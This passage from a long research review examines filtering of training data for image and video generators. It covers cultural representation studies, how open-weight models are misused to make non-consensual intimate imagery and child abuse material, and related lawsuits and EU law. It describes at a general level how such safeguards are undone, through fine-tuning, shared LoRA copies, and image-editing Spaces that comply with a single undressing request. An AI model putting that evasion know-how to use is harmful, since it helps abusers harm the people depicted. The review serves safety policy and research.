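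Finally, the testers used different data. A few pictures can show nearly everything a model needs to draw a subject, whereas a fact may appear only once in a specialist paper. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning data included papers behind some of the test questions, so a lack of relevant material cannot fully explain their result. But the models were trained on each paper only twice. An experiment could vary how often each tested fact appears and how many ways it is worded. If a few dozen varied repetitions restored the answers, the original result would reflect the fine-tuning data more than the filter.

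The last two explanations have the most direct evidence, because Glarou and Jaggi, as well as Maiwald and colleagues, found that recovery was easy without images. The difference between text and images may therefore be smaller than it looks.

A single experiment could compare how quickly models learn filtered pictures and filtered facts more fairly. Researchers could invent a set of creatures, each with a distinctive appearance and several arbitrary facts, and train two versions of a model that produces both text and images, one with the creatures in its training data and one without. Because the creatures are invented, the filtered data would be sure to contain no trace of them. The researchers could then fine-tune the filtered model on equal numbers of pictures and written facts, and measure how much of each it needed to match the unfiltered model. If the facts still took much longer to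 learn, the kind of content would be the likely cause. If the model learned both equally fast, the filters, tests or fine-tuning data in the earlier studies would be better explanations for the difference.

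## Cultural standards and what removal can do about them

Before filtering a dataset or editing a model, a developer has to decide what to remove. This is especially hard for "culturally inappropriate" content, because people use the phrase for three different problems:

- Offensive content is material that a community finds insulting or forbids, such as a picture of a sacred ritual.
- Misrepresentation is a stereotyped or false picture of a culture, such as a capital city drawn as a village of thatched huts.
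- Absence means that a model has seen too little of a culture to depict it.

Removal works best against offensive content. It can take away some of the material behind a stereotype, but it can't supply accurate depictions to replace it. It can also leave a culture even less represented by discarding some of the few images a collection has of it.

### What people do not want shown

Google researchers asked 5,629 people in 13 countries whether any aspect of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*). The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. The share who were unsure ranged from 21% to 36%.

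Religion was the most consistent theme. One Nigerian respondent named prayers, and one in Cameroon named ancestral libations. Others named painful history, such as slavery in the United States. A German respondent wanted no pictures of people because there are so many fake images.

Some answers were about accuracy. A Brazilian respondent objected to commercial depictions of samba and Carnival that ignore their context, and erasing Carnival from a model would not give that person what they wanted. Van Liemt and colleagues therefore propose two tiers. Filtering and concept erasure fit only the first, which covers content that a model should never generate, while the second covers content that it should generate only if it can do so accurately.

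The survey shows the range of opinion more reliably than it shows how common each view is. The researchers call the sample nationally representative, but by their own figures it included no Nigerians over 34, and more than half of the Americans were under 25.

Removal can be incomplete even when a community agrees on a prohibition. A ritual may have several names in local languages, and Moon and colleagues found that edits tested in English can fail on translated prompts.

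### Pictures that get a culture wrong

In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Kiden, Peter and colleagues set out to build a standard test of cultural sensitivity. They changed their plan after workshops with 34 people, some of whom warned that no universal test could work. Instead, they had small groups judge pictures of their own cultures. Group members first described their backgrounds and wrote down what they expected to see, then rated each picture and discussed the results.

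Groups from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda rated 312 images from Google's Gemini. Each group had one member of the research team and two or three other people. The groups found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and considered about half of those demeaning.

Groups could react very differently to the same kind of stereotype. The Ugandan group rated 60% of its images as demeaning, partly because Gemini drew poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image but rated none as demeaning, because the pictures matched the idealised view that Switzerland promotes to tourists.

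People within a group also disagreed. Two Nigerian men accepted a portrait that the group's only woman, who was also its only member still living in Nigeria, found demeaning. A German-speaking Swiss evaluator noticed that Gemini had drawn Bavarian lederhosen, but the French-speaking evaluators did not. The groups were so small that replacing one person could change the percentages a lot. The disagreements are still useful evidence that a single label for each image can hide a real difference of opinion.

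Removal helps when a stereotype consists of content that a filter can recognise. For example, Stable Diffusion drew Japanese people nude much less often when Schramowski and colleagues steered it away from inappropriate content. Removal is less useful for the pictures of Kampala, because erasing thatched huts would not teach the model what the city looks like and would make its pictures of some real villages less accurate.

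Broad corrections can also create new errors. Kiden and colleagues cite Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which resulted from an attempt to make its images more diverse regardless of the request.

### Comparing ten countries

In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) built CULTDIFF, a benchmark for comparing how well models depict buildings, clothing and food from ten countries. They listed 50 examples of each per country and generated pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Three people from each country compared generated pictures with real photographs and rated the generated pictures from 1 to 5.

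In all three categories, FLUX's average scores for matching the description were highest for the United States and the United Kingdom. The lowest scores were 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing, 1.55 for South Korean food and 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture.

The researchers conclude that the models do worse on countries with less material online, but the results only partly support this. China, which they class as well represented, came last for similarity to real photographs in all three categories with Stable Diffusion XL, while Azerbaijan came first for architecture with Stable Diffusion 3. Each country also had its own three raters, so some of the differences could come from how strict the raters were.

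Software is not yet a good substitute for these raters. The researchers trained a model to predict human similarity ratings, but its correlation with them was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. A distance based on FID correlated even more weakly, at −0.11 (negative because a lower FID is better). It would therefore be a poor check for cultural damage after filtering or editing.

### How SCoFT adds community images

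In *SCoFT* (2024), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues tried to correct misrepresentation by adding data. They recruited at least five people for each of five countries: China, India, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea. Each had lived in the country for at least five years and supplied 20 to 30 captioned images, either their own photographs or pictures found online. This gave 150 to 200 images per country, covering traditional and modern life.

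The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA. They added a penalty that keeps the model's response to a detailed caption close to its response to more general captions of the same image, because training on so few images can make a model copy them.

SCoFT also uses the original model's stereotypes as examples of what to avoid. For each community photograph, unmodified Stable Diffusion generates five pictures with the same layout from a simple caption and the country's name. SCoFT discards any that look too much like the photograph. Because the layouts match, the remaining pictures should differ from the photograph mostly in cultural details, such as the shape of a roof or the cut of a dress.

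During training, the model makes its own version of the scene, and the software compares it with both kinds of picture. It minimises

max(S(x, x⁺) − λ · S(x, x⁻) + m, 0)

where x is the new picture, x⁺ the community photograph and x⁻ one of the stereotyped pictures. S measures how different two pictures look to an image-recognition network, λ sets the weight of the stereotyped picture, and m is the required margin.

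Suppose λ is 1 and m is 0.2. If the new picture is 0.6 from the community photograph and 0.5 from the stereotype, the loss is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3, so training changes the weights. If the distances become 0.4 and 0.7, the sum is −0.1, which counts as a loss of zero, so training leaves the weights unchanged. Like some erasure methods, SCoFT pushes the model away from unwanted output, but it also moves the model towards the community photograph.

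The researchers asked 51 people from the five countries to rank pictures from four versions of the model. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Version | Represents the culture | Avoids stereotypes | Avoids offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Community images and copying penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Also compared visually with community images | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
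| Also pushed away from stereotypes (full SCoFT) | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

Each addition improved the average ranks, although Indian participants ranked the third version above full SCoFT overall. The ranks are relative, so they do not show how many stereotypes remained in the best pictures. The original model had a slightly higher CLIPScore than full SCoFT (0.813 versus 0.799), even though people generally ranked the original last.

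Liu and colleagues designed SCoFT for prompts that name a culture, and it may not change the images a model generates when the prompt doesn't mention one.

### Correcting pictures after generation

Users can also try to fix a picture by asking an image editor to adapt it to a particular country. This changes the picture but not the model's weights, so it is not model editing. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Ismaila and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with five families of open models and 17 experts from China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States, who judged only pictures of their own country.

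When a prompt named no country, the models already produced pictures that most resembled those for prompts naming the United States. A user who wanted a wedding or a breakfast from another country would have to ask for it or correct the result.

Repeated correction often made the pictures worse. After five rounds of edits meant to make a picture represent a country, the experts' scores had fallen by more than 40% on average. CLIPScore had risen by 0.7%, so an automatic check would not have detected the decline.

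The experts' score averages image quality and cultural representation, so the fall does not measure cultural loss alone. Scores fell by about 54% for the United States, almost the same as for Nigeria, so much of the damage was probably general. The fall also varied greatly by model, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 lost only about 3%.

Some faults were more clearly cultural. When asked to restyle a scene for another country, two of the models often changed the colours or added familiar symbols but left clothing and buildings mostly as they were. Pictures restyled for the United States stayed photographic, while those for other countries often looked like paintings.

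### How ordinary filters reduce cultural coverage

A filter can leave a culture out of the training data even if nobody intends to remove it. Many developers keep only English captions, or use a CLIP filter that favours them, as Hong and colleagues found with DataComp. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) gives the example of the kiji, Japan's national bird, which is more likely to appear in Japanese captions than in English ones.

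In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of an English-only filter. They trained CLIP-like image-text encoders on English pairs, on pairs in all languages, or on those same multilingual pairs with their text translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and they trained three copies of each to check for chance differences.

| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
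|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects worldwide | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet (mostly Western images) | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. It was also 32.5 percentage points less accurate on photographs from the poorest households than on those from the richest, compared with a gap of 27.4 points for the model trained on translated captions.

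A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have chosen the English filter. Without translation, the gain on household objects was very small, so keeping non-English captions may not be enough if the model learns little from them. Pouget and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on worldwide data first and then fine-tuning briefly on English data, which preserved more cultural knowledge without lowering scores on the usual tests.

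Starting with a larger collection does not necessarily make up for what a filter removes. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 billion pairs and compared 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP with 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. Because both sets were in English, the comparison separates the effect of the quality filter from that of language. The CLIP selection gave better results on Western-centred tests but worse results on tests of cultural diversity.

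Seven rare languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together made up only 0.8% of the data. Increasing their weight so that each made up 1% improved results for those languages and slightly worsened them for common ones. Māori started at 0.001%, so its share had to rise about a thousandfold. In an image generator, that much repetition could cause the model to copy training images, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2.

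These experiments tested whether encoders recognise things, not whether generators can draw them. The results still matter for generators because developers use such encoders to process prompts and select training images. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of safety filters. Even the "unfiltered" data in Wang and colleagues' study had passed Google's classifier for harmful images, so any cultural material that the classifier wrongly removed was missing from every version of the data.

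### Who decides what to remove

A safety classifier applies one policy to everyone's pictures. In the SHACE tests described earlier, the nudity detector counted bare bellies, armpits and feet. A filter with that policy could discard many pictures of saris, which often leave the midriff bare, and one group's standard of modesty would then leave another group underrepresented in the training data. A model such as LlavaGuard can apply a different policy if someone writes one.

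In China, the state sets much of the policy, which covers politics as well as social harm. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. A draft of the standard, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required developers to assess each source before collecting from it and barred them from using any source that contained "over 5% illegal and unhealthy" information.

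The meaning of that phrase changed between versions. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an early draft listed 11 illegal and 9 undesirable kinds of information, from opposition to the basic principles of the constitution to exaggerated headlines. A later technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, referred mainly to 29 types of safety risk.

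A companion standard covers training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft and notes in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Rejecting whole sources can discard a lot of acceptable material. If 6% of a site's million items were prohibited, the draft's 5% rule would also discard the other 940,000. If 4% were prohibited, the site would pass this first check, and later checks would have to find the 40,000 prohibited items. If a minority's websites often discuss a banned political subject, the rule could also remove their pictures of food, clothing and festivals.

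The practical effect of the rules is uncertain. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes strict requirements for sampling and labelling training data, but questions how far companies will follow them while rushing to release new models.

### A shared minimum or local standards

One answer to these differences is a short list of content that every developer removes. CSAM and NCII are the clearest candidates, because the harm to the person shown does not depend on the viewer's culture. A shared list also makes sense because developers usually train one model for users in many countries, and nobody can control where an open-weight model goes. Common definitions would also make safety tests easier to compare.

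The main danger is that the list would grow. If ten countries each wanted to ban a different 1% of a collection, a filter that satisfied them all would remove 10% of it for everyone. A vague entry such as "indecent images" would also leave the decision to whoever trains the classifier. A shared minimum is therefore easier to defend when each entry names a specific harm and comes with examples of what to keep.

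Local standards would allow for more disagreement. Van Liemt and colleagues suggest that a model could load settings for the user's region that make it more or less likely to refuse certain requests. A company could then block a sacred image in one country without deleting it from the training data for every other country.

But location is a poor guide to culture. One person surveyed in the United Arab Emirates named the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments as things AI should never show. Irish people living abroad reacted more strongly than those in Ireland to Gemini's repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness. Users of an open-weight model could also change the regional settings.

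Local control can mean control by a government or a majority, with little protection for minorities. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues that they had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognisable picture of their people. A government hostile to a minority could write a national standard that makes this kind of absence official policy.

Letting communities decide for themselves would avoid some of this, and some might choose to be left out. One workshop participant suggested that a model should refuse to depict a small community that does not want its material used for training. Filtering could support that choice, but a developer would need to know who can speak for the community. The disagreements in Kiden and colleagues' groups suggest that a few representatives would not be enough.

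## Released models and how they are misused

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are the clearest cases for removal, and people have used released models to make both. Studying how people use these models shows what happens when users choose their own tools, share modified copies and keep trying. These observations are weaker evidence of cause than a controlled training run, because released models differ in capability, popularity and access as well as in how their developers filtered the training data or edited the models.

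### From DALL·E 2 to SDXL

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022 after filtering explicit images out of its training data. It also kept the weights private, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still generated some explicit images with the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on a large scale. Because OpenAI used all these safeguards together, nobody can tell how much the data filter contributed.

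Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. Its training data included pornography, and users could switch off the safety filter on its output. Other people soon published versions fine-tuned for sexual content, along with tools that could teach the model a particular person's face from a few photographs. "Nudify" apps later let people with no technical skill make fake nude images of real people.

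Stability AI used LAION's classifier to filter adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Some users lost interest, and one wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the model because it could not make NSFW content. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about explicit images in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to including them.

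The researchers counted variants of each model on Civitai, a site where people share fine-tuned models. The last column of the table is an estimate calculated from the two columns before it.

| Family | Explicit training images filtered | NSFW variants | NSFW variants per harmless one | Harmless variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Little | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
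| SDXL | Not reported | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and less sexual use, but note that changes in design or users' preferences may also have contributed. The last column suggests that the model's overall popularity mattered a great deal. Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer NSFW variants than version 1.x, but also about 80 times fewer harmless ones, so people were building on it far less for any purpose. Relative to harmless variants, NSFW ones fell by about 60%.

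The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. But users also complained that version 2.0 was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, a problem that may have had more to do with its new text encoder. In the direct test described earlier, version 2.0 produced about half as many images with nudity as version 1.4, a much smaller difference than the one on Civitai. The filter may not have prevented much abuse, because anyone who found version 2.0 unhelpful could keep using version 1.5.

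### Distorted bodies in Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 in December 2022. It explained that the earlier filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made people harder to generate.

After Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was released in June 2024, users again complained about distorted bodies. They posted generated images of people with twisted or missing limbs, especially people lying down, and many blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. The experience with version 2.0 makes this explanation plausible, but no published comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model has confirmed it.

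Other evidence is mixed. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering caused no measurable loss of quality, but their scores might not reflect a problem limited to bodies in unusual poses. The later version 3.5 Large often produced damaged images in Leng and colleagues' tests, even for harmless prompts. This suggests a more general weakness that could also have affected its predecessor.

### What Black Forest Labs says it does

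Some of Stable Diffusion's creators went on to found Black Forest Labs, whose *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the company's current safeguards in unusual detail. The company filters several kinds of nudity and pornography from its training data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It then fine-tunes the trained model in several rounds to prevent it from producing CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery from text prompts or uploaded photographs.

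Before releasing five FLUX.2 models, the company had an outside firm, Cinder, test them with about 3,800 prompts. Some prompts combined features that were harmless separately but would make an illegal image together. Human reviewers classified the results. Safety fine-tuning had reduced the models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints.

Those earlier checkpoints therefore had roughly 4 to 50 times as many vulnerabilities as the released models. If they were trained on the same filtered data, filtering alone left many vulnerabilities for the later edits to remove. The smallest models had the fewest vulnerabilities, perhaps partly because they are less capable. The company's comparison with rivals gives each model's failure rate relative to the worst performer, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers cannot tell from it how often a determined user would succeed.

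Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation did not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRA add-ons. It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an abuser would need. This expectation should be treated with caution because, in the retraining experiments with Stable Diffusion, a few hundred updates restored much of what several edits had removed.

### Ten families of video generators

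Video generators are following a similar path to image generators, according to a study by Kamachee and colleagues that first appeared in December 2025. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. After grouping each developer's related versions, they counted ten open-weight families.

The researchers looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but few provided usable counts. They chose six Reddit forums, three of them for NSFW content, as well as Civitai and an archive of its models. For each family they calculated

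ratio = share of NSFW search results / share of harmless search results

A ratio above 1 means a family is more prominent in NSFW content than in harmless content. The table shows five of the ten families. Each cell lists the family's share of the harmless results, followed by its share of the NSFW results.

| Family | Reddit posts | Model variants | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
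| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% / 0.2% | 13.6% / 0.7% | no data |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the NSFW results on Reddit but 40% of the harmless ones. On Civitai, Wan's 94% share of NSFW videos mostly reflects its popularity, because it also had 91% of the harmless videos. The researchers describe HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for NSFW content too, but each had a larger share of the NSFW content than of the harmless content in only one of the three comparisons.

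Kamachee and colleagues argue that abuse is predictable when a developer trains a realistic video generator without effective filtering, adds no adequate safeguards after training and then releases the weights. They base this on the video counts, the history of Stable Diffusion and research on safeguards.

The video counts alone only weakly support the argument, because the developers published so little about their data. Wan's technical report was the only one to mention filtering NSFW material, in a single sentence, yet Wan was the most prominent family in two of the three NSFW counts. Its filter may have been weak, but Alibaba, Wan's developer, did not answer the researchers' questions. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, yet the model's share of NSFW results was tiny. Differences in quality, ease of use or unreported filtering could explain these exceptions.

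Search counts are also a rough measure. A search result may be a question about a model rather than something made with it, and names such as "Cosmos" have other meanings. NSFW results include fictional characters and consenting adults. The researchers used these results as a proxy for NCII because searching for NCII directly would have raised ethical and legal problems. Private groups and most nudify apps do not appear in the counts.

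The counts can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the researchers applied the Reddit method to Grok Imagine, a closed generator from xAI that deliberately allowed some sexual content, and found a ratio of only 0.58. Weeks later, people began using Grok's image editor to make NCII on a large scale. One analysis counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour in January 2026. Closed weights let a company block such requests but offer little protection if the company allows them.

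### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

People can misuse an open-weight model without downloading it. Hugging Face hosts Spaces, small web apps that run models in a browser, often for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026) tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so after one plain request.

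The test shows that this ability is easy to access, but one request per model is too few to estimate a success rate reliably. It also does not show whether the two models that failed had better-filtered training data, were edited for safety after training, or were less capable.

The researchers then had a language model review the code of popular Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 tasks. Only 3% of the Spaces checked their outputs for unsafe content, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. In most Spaces, then, whatever the model's developer did to the training data or weights may be the only technical obstacle to unsafe output.

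To learn what people wanted from such tools, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week. A classifier labelled 73% of them (about 790) as sexual. Of those, 83% (about 655) were for undressing or sexualising a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. But it could be too high, since people who got an error may have tried again with different wording, and the researchers kept no account data to count individuals. They could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

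Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent the company a letter asking how it reviewed tools that make such content before making them public. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A host could use this test to screen apps without relying on their names or descriptions.

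### What abuse reports count

Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI and child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. They cover AI-generated CSAM and other uses, such as guides to grooming children, so the totals are not counts of images.

The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues give the increase as 26,362%, which is so large partly because the 2024 count was so small. Totals like these also depend on how hard people look for the material and how companies report it. Amazon's false alarms in 2025 are an extreme example.

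Evidence on adults is more scattered. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. They found manipulated sexual images still online for eight of the 50. Many of the others appeared on pages that advertised nudify tools beside their name or portrait, or in search results for content that may have disappeared or never existed.

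These figures show that the problem is serious and growing. None of them records which model produced each image, so they cannot show whether filtered models contributed less to the problem.

### Added difficulty and shared copies

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on one model are worthwhile even when abusers can use another. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, so even a modest obstacle may stop them. The researchers compare this with online piracy, where removing links to pirated films and music from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find copies.

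*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, an average of more than 400 downloads per variant. Filtering training data makes work for the first person who fine-tunes the model, but that person can share the result, and everyone else only has to download it. These figures therefore support making abuse tools harder to find more than they support filtering training data.

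Hosting sites can interrupt this sharing, at least for a while. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies and new laws. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Some remained there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. The ban made the models harder to find, but its effect was limited while another site accepted the same files.

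Few people restored sexual content to Stable Diffusion 2.x, which suggests that filtering can discourage misuse. But users had little reason to restore it, because less filtered models were already available. If every capable model were strongly filtered, a skilled user would have more reason to fine-tune one and share it. The history of Stable Diffusion doesn't show whether filtering would still help in that case.

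A filter probably adds the most protection when a specialised copy is hard to create, find and run. Better safeguards within the weights only make the copy harder to create. *GIFT*, mentioned earlier, reportedly resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW images, but one person with enough time might still get past it and share the result.

### Lawsuits over Grok and Stable Diffusion

Plaintiffs in the United States are trying to hold developers responsible. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI (now SpaceXAI). Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege that someone used Grok to turn real photographs of the teenagers into CSAM, and that xAI knowingly profited from a generator that lacked standard protections.

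In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers added two more plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. According to Lieff Cabraser, the amended complaint alleges that Stability AI trained open-weight models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies built nudify apps on those models.

The Stanford audit gives some support to the claim about training data, but it did not establish which images each model was trained on. Stability AI says it used filtered data and did not release version 1.5 itself.

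The lawyers also argue that a company whose model could make explicit deepfakes of adults would have known that the model could make them of children. This argument does not require any CSAM in the training data, because it relies on the model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately.

In a separate class action over Grok, survivors of child sexual abuse allege that xAI trained the model on recordings of their abuse, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. Outside researchers cannot check this claim the way they checked LAION-5B, because xAI's training data is not public.

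Developers may also be liable for misuse under state law. In April 2025, Arkansas authorised its attorney general to sue developers of image generators used to make deepfakes, if the developers lacked reasonable safeguards.

### The European ban on nudification apps

A European Union ban on AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

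The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits companies from supplying a system in two situations. One is when the system's purpose is to make such material. The other is when three conditions hold together:

- People could foreseeably and repeatedly make the material with the system.
- They could do so without "significant technical modification".
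- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

The ban also applies to people and organisations that use a system to make such material. For adults, it covers only realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

The law does not require any particular safeguard. An explanatory passage in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists data cleaning as one option, along with refusal training, output controls and abuse detection. Measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the model from producing the material or sufficiently reduce the chance that it does. A developer who filters data but never tests the resulting model would therefore have a weak defence.

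The phrase "significant technical modification" could matter a great deal for open-weight models. A filtered model that produces sexualized images of someone only after extensive fine-tuning might fall outside the ban, whereas an image editor that undresses someone after one plain request needs no modification. Filtering could therefore have legal value even if a determined user can undo it. It is less clear whether loading a ready-made LoRA counts as significant modification, because training the add-on may take skill but using it takes almost none.

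Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and sites that direct people to nudify tools. The Commission's guidelines may clarify some of this. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### European rules on training data

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists cleaning training data as one example of a possible measure, alongside checking inputs and outputs and fine-tuning a model to refuse requests. The chapter applies only to models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, and it does not specify how much harmful material a developer must remove.

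A separate duty, which applies more widely, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the Commission. The template covers how they avoid or remove illegal content, and describes such measures as "advisable" when the data is likely to contain such material, particularly CSAM. Companies do not have to reveal trade secrets or specific details of their internal practices.

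Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) shows how little a company may disclose in such a summary. It covers FLUX 3, which was trained on more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. It states that the company has signed the code of practice and removes illegal or harmful content through preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and it links to a separate policy. It does not give the filters' error rates or the amount of content they removed.
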